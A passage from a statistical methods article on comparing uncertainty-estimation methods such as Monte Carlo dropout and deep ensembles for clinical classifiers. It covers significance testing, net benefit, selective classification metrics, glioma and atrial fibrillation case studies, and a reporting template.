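$$y_{m,i}\sim\mathcal N(\mu_m+\gamma_i,\ \sigma_m^2).$$

The term $\gamma_i$ allows for draws that are easy or hard for every method, and $\sigma_m$ measures how erratic method $m$ is. The score was the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to predictions of a number. The table gives the probability that Monte Carlo dropout has a better average score than the deep ensemble:

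| Dataset | 30 cases | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Strength of concrete | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht hulls | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

On the energy data, dropout is almost certainly better with 50 training cases and almost certainly worse with 200. The training size needed to tell which method is better also varies by dataset. On the concrete data, 200 cases are not enough, while on the robot arm data dropout is ahead from the smallest training size.

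A probability near 0 or 1 can also accompany a small difference. At 200 cases, the average scores on the energy data were 0.095 for dropout and 0.090 for the ensemble. The probability is extreme because 50 draws are enough to estimate the averages precisely. But the draws overlap heavily, since all come from the same 538 cases, so the certainty applies to this dataset and not to other buildings.

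Zhan and colleagues did not test classification, and they leave open whether the same patterns hold there. Their study is good evidence that which of these two methods is better can depend on training size, but a clinical researcher cannot learn from it at what size the order changes, or in which direction.

### The minimum detectable difference

Certainty about the average doesn't mean that a new experiment would show the same winner. Zhan and colleagues therefore calculate a minimum detectable difference, the smallest true difference for which a new experiment would put the better method ahead with a probability of 80%:

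$$\text{MDD}=z_{0.80}\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\mu_A-\mu_B)+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}.$$

The first term under the root is the remaining uncertainty about the average difference, and the other two measure how much each method's results vary between training sets. On the simulated data with 50 training cases, the observed difference of 0.015 was below the minimum detectable difference of 0.021, so dropout would have only a 72% chance of performing better in a new experiment. Raising that chance to 80% took at least 200 training cases.

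The paper's appendix gives $z_{0.80}$ as 1.28, which is the 0.90 quantile of the standard normal distribution. The correct value is 0.84, so anyone who copies the formula could repeat the error. The published result is consistent with 0.84. A 72% chance with a difference of 0.015 implies a square-root term of about 0.026, and 0.84 × 0.026 is roughly 0.022, close to the reported 0.021. Using 1.28 would give 0.033.

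"Detectable" is a weak standard here, because the new experiment only has to rank the two methods correctly. Most sample size calculations require an 80% chance of a significant result, which means a true difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. For one cohort with a standard error of 0.05, that is an AUROC difference of 0.14. Pooling twelve such cohorts lowers it to 0.04, provided the true difference is the same in all of them. A researcher can calculate this before training any models, using a rough estimate of the standard error from an earlier study.

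### Testing several metrics

Comparing three methods in pairs on four metrics takes twelve tests. If the methods were all equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 46%. Because the metrics are related, the actual chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Song and colleagues' table of seven methods, eight cohorts and four metrics allows 672 pairwise comparisons, and about 34 of them would be significant by chance if the methods were equally good.

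Holm's procedure also works here, since Demšar points out that it can cover hypotheses of different types. Suppose the researcher tests the ensemble against dropout on four metrics, with the AUROC result from the twelve cohorts and three other p-values made up for illustration:

| Metric | p | Holm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.011 | 0.0125 | Significant |
| AUROC | 0.026 | 0.0167 | Not significant |
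| AUPRC | 0.040 | – | Not tested |
| F1 | 0.300 | – | Not tested |

Without the correction, the paper would have claimed an advantage on three metrics. Naming one primary metric in advance avoids most of the loss of statistical power that the correction causes. The researcher tests that metric at the 0.05 level and reports the others with intervals but no claims of significance.

Published studies often correct for the number of methods but not the number of metrics. Fredsgaard and colleagues adjusted for 55 pairs separately on each of three measures, so the chance of at least one false claim in the whole study could be up to 15%. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026), which compares image models on brain tissue slides, applied the corrected t-test to its folds and then Holm's procedure to the six pairs within each task and metric. Correcting within each metric is reasonable if readers treat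 each metric as a separate question, but it is too lenient if the paper then highlights whichever metric gave the best result.

Benavoli and colleagues object that such corrections depend on the analyst's plans. An analyst who compares one method with four others divides the 0.05 threshold by 4, while one who compares all five with one another divides it by 10, so the two can reach different conclusions from the same numbers. Writing the plan before the experiment limits this problem but does not remove it. Benavoli and colleagues propose using a hierarchical model to shrink all the differences instead, but they leave its extension to many methods for future work.

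### When the difference is not significant

A non-significant result often means only that the study was too small. If the true AUROC difference is 0.02 and the standard error is 0.05, a test in one cohort will be significant about 7% of the time. To be significant, the observed difference has to be at least 0.098, nearly five times the true one. Reaching 80% power would take 49 such cohorts, even with no real variation between them.

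Benavoli and colleagues found that non-significant results rarely came with good evidence that two classifiers were equally accurate. They made 540 comparisons of classifiers on 54 datasets, and 341 were not significant in the corrected t-test. Only 74 of these (22%) had a probability above 95% that the two accuracies were within one percentage point of each other. Two of the datasets had nearly the same p-value (0.62 and 0.60), but almost all the fold differences were within a percentage point in one and were spread much more widely in the other.

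A difference can also be consistent enough to reach statistical significance but far too small to matter. Two versions of the same decision tree method differed significantly across the 54 datasets, with a p-value below 0.001, but the Bayesian analysis showed that they were almost certainly equivalent in practice.

To show that two methods perform equally well, a researcher has to set a margin in advance, such as an AUROC difference of 0.05, and show that the whole interval for the difference lies within it. A 90% interval is standard because it corresponds to two one-sided tests at 5%. If only one direction matters, as when a hospital wants to replace an ensemble with a single network that needs less compute, the researcher only has to show that the single network is not worse by more than the margin. Datta and Miranda Soberanis ran such a non-inferiority test, with margins of 0.05 and 0.10,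 to see whether 50 blood measurements could replace 1,000.

These tests need more patients than most cohorts have. With a standard error of 0.05, the 90% interval extends 0.082 on either side of the estimate, so it cannot fit within a margin of 0.05 even if the observed difference is zero. The cohort would have to be at least 2.7 times as large.

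## Choosing a method for a clinical use and reporting the comparison

A hospital that wants a classifier has to pick one even when no statistical test can distinguish between the candidates. The measure that should guide the choice depends on what staff will do with the output.

| What staff do with the output | Measure to compare | What the method has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed number of places to the highest-ranked patients | Sick patients among those who get a place | The order of the patients |
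| Intervene for everyone above a certain risk | Net benefit at that risk | The order, and the probabilities near the threshold |
| Review the cases the method is least sure of | Errors left among the cases nobody reviews | The decisions, and the order of the uncertainty scores |

### A fixed number of places

If a clinic has six biopsy appointments for the ten patients, method A's ranking finds all four sick patients and method B's finds three. With any other number of appointments, the two methods find equally many, so A's better AUROC helps only a clinic with exactly six.

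A count like this needs a baseline. Assigning six places at random would reach 2.4 sick patients on average. If the number of places changes from week to week, the clinic can average the count over the likely range or use AUROC instead.

Calibration matters here only when two hospitals with separately trained models share one waiting list, because a patient's place on the list then depends on which hospital's model tends to give higher probabilities.

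### Acting above a risk threshold

Suppose doctors intervene for everyone with a predicted risk of at least $t$. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a study of opioid misuse screening, describes this threshold as the risk at which a decision maker would be indifferent between intervening and not. It therefore implies an exchange rate between unnecessary interventions and missed disease. Net benefit uses that rate to subtract false positives from true positives:

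$$\text{NB}(t)=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

At a threshold of 0.2, each unnecessary intervention has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so four of them cancel one detected case. At a threshold of 0.4, the weight is 0.67, so an average of 1.5 unnecessary interventions cancels one detected case. The comparison always includes two strategies that need no model: intervening for everyone and intervening for no one.

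| | Sick and healthy flagged at 0.2 | Net benefit at 0.2 | Sick and healthy flagged at 0.4 | Net benefit at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 4 and 6 | 0.250 | 3 and 0 | **0.300** |
| Method B | 4 and 3 | **0.325** | 3 and 1 | 0.233 |
| Everyone | 4 and 6 | 0.250 | 4 and 6 | 0 |
| No one | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

B has a higher net benefit at a threshold of 0.2, and A has a higher net benefit at 0.4. At 0.2, A flags all ten patients, which gives the same result as intervening on everyone without a model. B spares three healthy patients, and its net benefit is 0.075 higher. Dividing this difference by the weight of 0.25 gives 0.3, or 30 fewer unnecessary interventions per 100 patients. A's low probabilities gave it an F1 of zero at a cut-off of 0.5, but they don't reduce its net benefit at 0.4.

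With ten patients, this result is fragile. B gives patient 4 a probability of exactly 0.20, and A gives patient 10 the same. If doctors intervened only above 0.2, B would miss patient 4 and its net benefit would drop to 0.225, worse than treating everyone, while A's would rise to 0.275. Logistic recalibration of A on the same ten patients leaves its net benefit at 0.250. It spares four healthy patients the intervention at the 0.2 threshold but lowers patient 4's probability to 0.19, so A misses that case. At this threshold, one missed case offsets four avoided interventions.

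*Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* points out that different patients and clinicians can have different thresholds. A decision curve therefore plots net benefit over the range of thresholds that clinicians consider reasonable. The researcher should agree on that range with them before seeing any results, because on the ten patients the choice of range determines which method looks better.

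Net benefit cannot exceed the prevalence, so it also differs between cohorts for reasons unrelated to the method. Standardised net benefit divides by the prevalence, which makes the maximum 1 in every cohort. At a threshold of 0.2, it is 0.63 for A and 0.81 for B. Van Calster and colleagues note that decision scientists dislike this version because a model's usefulness depends partly on the prevalence.

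A small cohort can leave net benefit very uncertain. *Development and validation of a predictive model for short-term symptom relief*, a study of organophosphate poisoning, validated its model on 42 patients. At a 10% threshold, the model's net benefit was 0.254 (95% interval 0.127 to 0.384), against 0.233 for treating everyone. Much of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about prevalence, which shifts both figures together, so the difference between them is more precise than the interval suggests. But the published values match a model that flagged all 13 patients with the outcome and 21 of the other 29. If it had missed one of the 13, its net benefit would have been 0.230, below that of treating everyone.

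Van Calster and colleagues ask for confidence intervals except for net benefit, because they argue that intervals and p-values for clinical utility contradict the principles of decision analysis. A doctor who has to act today should take the option with the highest expected benefit, even if its advantage is small. But someone deciding whether to recruit more patients or publish a claim that one method is better still needs the interval.

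### The STRATOS guidance and machine-learning practice

Van Calster and colleagues wrote their review for STRATOS, an international initiative that produces guidance on statistical methods for observational studies. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final version in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). It names four things as essential to report:

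- AUROC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted probabilities, drawn separately for patients with and without the disease.

Of the 32 measures in the review, 17 met both of its criteria, 14 met one, and only F1 met neither. The preprint gives a rating for each measure:

| Measure | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
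| AUROC | Recommended | It measures discrimination and nothing else |
| AUPRC | Inadvisable | It ignores true negatives, and so mixes discrimination with usefulness |
| F1 | Inadvisable | Wrong probabilities can score better than correct ones, and it ignores true negatives |
| ECE | Neither inadvisable nor essential | One number hides where the probabilities are wrong and in which direction |
| Brier score, log loss | Neither inadvisable nor essential | They are sound, but separate measures of discrimination and calibration tell more |
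| Net benefit | Recommended | It shows whether decisions improve |

Only one of the four metrics in the usual comparison table is on the recommended list. The ADNEX ovarian tumour model shows why the reviewers object to F1. Recalibration lowered its ECE from 0.091 to 0.017 and slightly raised net benefit at the 10% threshold, from 0.443 to 0.444, but F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.76. The recalibrated model found about 13 more cancers and led to about 105 more advanced operations on benign tumours. That is roughly eight extra operations per extra cancer found, and using a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine.

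Machine-learning researchers often recommend F1 and AUPRC for rare diseases. Van Calster and colleagues respond that the rarity of a disease in the population and the harm of missing it in a clinical decision do not determine each other. Machine-learning researchers also typically set the classification threshold at 0.5 or search for the value with the best score, and they tend to report calibration as a single ECE. The guidance instead calls for a medical reason for the threshold and a calibration plot.

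Some of this disagreement arises because developers and reviewers have different goals. The developer of a new kind of ensemble often has no particular decision in mind, so there is no threshold at which to compute net benefit. The reviewers also limit their claims, making none about tasks such as lesion detection, where true negatives can't be counted.

The guidance is mainly about judging one model, so a comparison of several should add a proper score such as the Brier score. Sixty patients are also too few for a smoothed calibration plot, but a plot of predicted probabilities works at any sample size because it can show each patient as a dot. For a cohort this small, a sensible core is AUROC, net benefit, the Brier score and the dot plot.

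### Sending uncertain cases to a clinician

Here the method decides most cases by itself and passes on the ones with the highest uncertainty scores. The useful distinction is then between cases the method gets wrong and cases it gets right. Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, use four measures:

- The AUROC for errors is the chance that a random wrong case has a higher uncertainty score than a random correct one.
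- Average precision for errors treats the wrong cases as the positives. For a random order it is about equal to the error rate $\varepsilon$.
- Lift is average precision divided by $\varepsilon$. It is about 1 for a random order and cannot exceed $1/\varepsilon$.
- The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average error rate among the cases that the method keeps, over every possible number of kept cases. Lower is better.

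To compute AURC, sort the $N$ cases from most to least certain and let $e_{(j)}$ be 1 if case $j$ in this order is wrong and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{AURC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}e_{(j)}.$$

The ten patients can serve as an example if we treat a probability near 0.5 as uncertain. With a cut-off of 0.5, method A wrongly classifies patients 1 to 4 as negative, and method B gets patients 4 and 5 wrong.

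| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.40 | **0.20** |
| AUROC for errors | **0.917** | 0.781 |
| Average precision for errors | **0.917** | 0.667 |
| Lift | 2.3 | **3.3** |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.149 | **0.085** |

Method A misses every sick patient but still looks better at detecting errors, because three of its four mistakes have probabilities just below 0.5 and are easy to find. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a worse classifier can gain from adding mistakes that are easy to detect, since each method's own errors determine its test set. They recommend AURC because it also rewards a method for making fewer mistakes.

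*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which Jaeger co-wrote, shows that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. With ten cases, an error on the most certain one adds 0.29 to AURC and an error on the least certain adds 0.01, a ratio of 29. The paper's alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of undetected errors by all $N$ cases instead of only the kept ones, which reduces the ratio to 10. On the ten patients, AUGRC is 0.120 for A and 0.065 for B, so the order stays the same. In a benchmark with 13 uncertainty scores, switching to AUGRC substantially changed the rankings on five of six datasets.

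A hospital that knows how many cases its clinicians can review does not need these averages. If a clinician can review three of the ten cases, each method leaves seven, of which only patient 4 is misclassified, so the methods are equal for this hospital. The error rate among the kept cases does not measure how well the clinician handles the reviewed ones, and it counts a missed tumour the same as a false alarm unless the researcher weights the errors.

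The plain network also belongs in this comparison. Jaeger and colleagues tested a range of uncertainty scores on new and altered images, including several from Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes. The simplest score, the probability a plain network assigns to its predicted class, performed best overall.

### Three methods on 236 brain tumour patients

In a study published in September 2026, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues applied the four measures to glioma, a type of brain tumour. Their network reads four kinds of MRI scan, outlines the tumour and predicts three features that influence treatment: whether the IDH gene is mutated, whether parts of chromosomes 1 and 19 are missing (1p/19q co-deletion), and the tumour's grade. They trained it on 1,466 cases and tested it on 236 patients from two other collections. The methods they compared were dropout with 30 passes, an ensemble of five networks,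 and a combination in which each network in the ensemble also used dropout. They counted an outline as an error if its Dice score, which measures overlap with the reference outline from 0 to 1, was 0.70 or lower.

Each cell gives the values for dropout, the ensemble and the combination, in that order, with a single best value in bold:

| Task | Error rate | AUROC for errors | Average precision for errors | Lift | AURC |
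|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDH mutation | 0.18, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.73, 0.72, 0.73 | **0.42**, 0.37, 0.34 | **2.37**, 2.15, 2.03 | 0.10, 0.10, **0.09** |
| 1p/19q status | 0.10, 0.10, **0.09** | 0.84, 0.84, 0.81 | 0.37, **0.39**, 0.26 | 3.55, **3.90**, 2.84 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 |
| Tumour grade | 0.29, 0.30, **0.28** | 0.78, **0.80**, 0.78 | 0.59, **0.61**, 0.51 | 2.00, **2.04**, 1.82 | 0.12, 0.13, 0.12 |
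| Tumour outline | 0.17, 0.13, **0.12** | 0.95, 0.94, **0.96** | **0.82**, 0.65, 0.79 | 4.95, 4.91, **6.37** | 0.13, 0.12, 0.12 |

No method led on every task and measure, and most intervals overlap widely. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues treat the differences as trends and do not claim that any method is better. They chose the dropout rate of 0.25 using results from the test patients, which may have slightly improved dropout's results. They did not repeat the comparison with newly trained networks.

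On the tumour outlines, dropout has the higher average precision (0.82 against 0.79), but the combination has the higher lift (6.37 against 4.95). The two measures favour different methods because dropout produced more poor outlines, about 39 among the 236 patients against about 29 for the combination. With 39 errors, even a perfect uncertainty score would give a lift of only about 6, so dropout could not have matched the combination's lift. A radiologist would probably care most that the combination produced about ten fewer poor outlines.

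The accuracy for 1p/19q is misleading. Of 230 patients with a known status, 25 had the co-deletion, so calling every tumour intact would have had an accuracy of 0.89. Dropout had an accuracy of 0.90, a balanced accuracy of 0.56, a macro F1 of 0.57 and an AUROC of 0.85. Only one set of counts fits the published accuracy, balanced accuracy and macro F1, with the network correctly flagging 3 of the 25 co-deleted tumours and wrongly flagging 2 intact ones. Its F1 for the co-deletion itself is then 0.20, the same as for flagging every tumour as co-deleted.

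The AUROC of 0.85 means that the ranking, as with method A, is much better than the decisions at the current cut-off, so a lower cut-off should find many more of the 25 co-deletions. The good error detection largely reflects the same ranking, because 22 of the 24 errors are missed co-deletions. The network gives nearly everyone the same answer, so finding its errors is almost the same task as finding co-deletions, and the AUROCs for the two tasks are close, at 0.84 and 0.85 respectively.

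### Pulse signals from 24 people

Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning*, compared eight techniques on signals from photoplethysmography, which measures the pulse by shining light into the skin, as a smartwatch does. One task was to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in 25-second recordings from the wrist. These are some of the results for the smaller of their two networks:

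| | ECE | Log loss | AUROC | Fibrillation recordings found | Normal recordings cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.122 | 1.153 | 0.81 | **67%** | 77% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.071 | 0.880 | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.076 | 0.927 | **0.83** | 54% | 88% |
| Dropout, then isotonic regression | **0.048** | 0.734 | 0.82 | 36% | 95% |
| Ensemble, then isotonic regression | 0.062 | **0.705** | **0.83** | 37% | **96%** |

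Choosing by ECE would select the method that detects the fewest fibrillation recordings. That method ranks recordings as well as it did before recalibration, but it misses more fibrillation because the cut-off stayed the same when the probabilities changed. The order of the methods by ECE also depends on the network. In the larger network, the ensemble had a lower ECE than dropout (0.074 against 0.087), the reverse of the order in the table.

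Bench and colleagues also computed ECE separately for recordings with and without fibrillation. For dropout with isotonic regression, ECE rose from 0.048 overall to 0.338 and 0.229. They take this to mean that the probabilities are unreliable within each class, and they would weigh these values heavily when choosing a method. This overstates what the values show, because splitting patients by the true diagnosis creates gaps between confidence and accuracy for any method that is less than certain. Suppose a method gives 100 patients a risk of 30% and 30 of them are sick. It is perfectly calibrated, and it classifies all 100 as healthy with 70% confidence. It is right about all 70 healthy patients, a gap of 0.3, and wrong about all 30 sick ones, a gap of 0.7. Splitting patients by something the doctor knows beforehand, such as age or sex, avoids this problem.

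The test set has 15,377 recordings from only 24 people, 19 with fibrillation and 5 without. All the evidence about false alarms therefore comes from five people, and an ECE difference of 0.005 between dropout and the ensemble could easily change with a different five people.

### A procedure that can end without a winner

1. Name the use, the primary measure, and the threshold, number of places or review workload, before computing any results.
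2. Set a margin, the smallest difference that would change the decision. A net benefit of 0.02, for instance, is worth two more detected cases per 100 patients with no extra false positives.
3. Drop any method that doesn't improve on the baselines. These are the plain network, logistic regression and, for net benefit, intervening for everyone or no one.
4. Compute the paired difference between the remaining methods in each cohort, with an interval. Pool the cohorts if there are enough of them.
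5. Compare the interval with the margin.

| Interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely beyond the margin, in one method's favour | Prefer that method |
| Excludes zero but includes differences smaller than the margin | That method is better, perhaps by too little to matter |
| Entirely within the margin on both sides | The methods are equivalent, so take the cheaper one |
| Anything else | No method can be preferred |

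Small cohorts will often lead to the last row, where no method can be preferred on performance, and researchers should be willing to publish that result. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* found that the claimed improvement had a more than 30% probability of being false in most classification papers and 25% of segmentation papers. When performance doesn't favor any method, the hospital can choose by cost, speed or ease of maintenance. There is then a strong case for a single recalibrated network over an ensemble that needs five times the computing.

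Choosing between two methods requires less evidence than making a general claim about which is better. In the twelve hypothetical cohorts, the ensemble had about an 86% chance of being truly better than dropout in the next cohort, although the prediction interval for the difference included zero. A hospital that must install one of the two, at similar cost, should choose the ensemble, but these results don't justify claiming in a paper that the ensemble will do better at every hospital.

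### A reporting template

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, provide a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or evaluate a prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. It replaces the TRIPOD checklist of 2015. A comparison of several methods across cohorts needs some further details, most of which the paper has to state only once:

- the intended use, the primary measure and the margin, with the date on which the researchers fixed them
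- the splits, random seeds, tuning effort and recalibration for every method
- the cut-off, where it came from, and whether a patient exactly at the cut-off counts as flagged
- the number and type of bins for ECE, which edge each bin includes, and whether the bins hold disease probabilities or confidence
- the software and version for AUPRC, if the paper reports it
- the method for the intervals, and whether it resamples patients or single recordings.

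The results then need one row per cohort for each pair of methods, including the cohorts in which the favoured method lost. Here is one such row, set out vertically, for an invented cohort in which doctors would intervene at a risk of 20%:

| Hospital 3: 60 patients, 15 sick (25%), one record each | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout | Paired difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit at 0.2 (primary measure) | 0.154 | 0.142 | 0.01 (−0.05 to 0.07) |
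| Sick patients flagged and missed | 13 and 2 | 12 and 3 | – |
| Healthy patients flagged and cleared | 15 and 30 | 14 and 31 | – |
| AUROC (95% interval) | 0.80 (0.62 to 0.91) | 0.77 (0.59 to 0.89) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Brier score (0.188 for predicting the prevalence) | 0.151 | 0.158 | −0.007 (−0.029 to 0.015) |
| Average predicted risk | 0.27 | 0.22 | – |
| ECE, five equal-count bins (simulated reference) | 0.11 (0.09) | 0.12 (0.09) | Not tested |

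The baseline net benefits are 0.138 for logistic regression, 0.133 for the plain network and 0.063 for intervening on every patient. Readers can calculate F1 from the counts.

With a margin of 0.02, this hospital can't prefer either method. The ensemble could lead by as much as 0.07 or dropout by as much as 0.05, according to the 95% interval, and either lead would matter to patients. If the two methods were equally good and kept disagreeing on the same share of patients, the researchers would need at least about 540 patients, nine times the current number, before the interval could fit within the margin.
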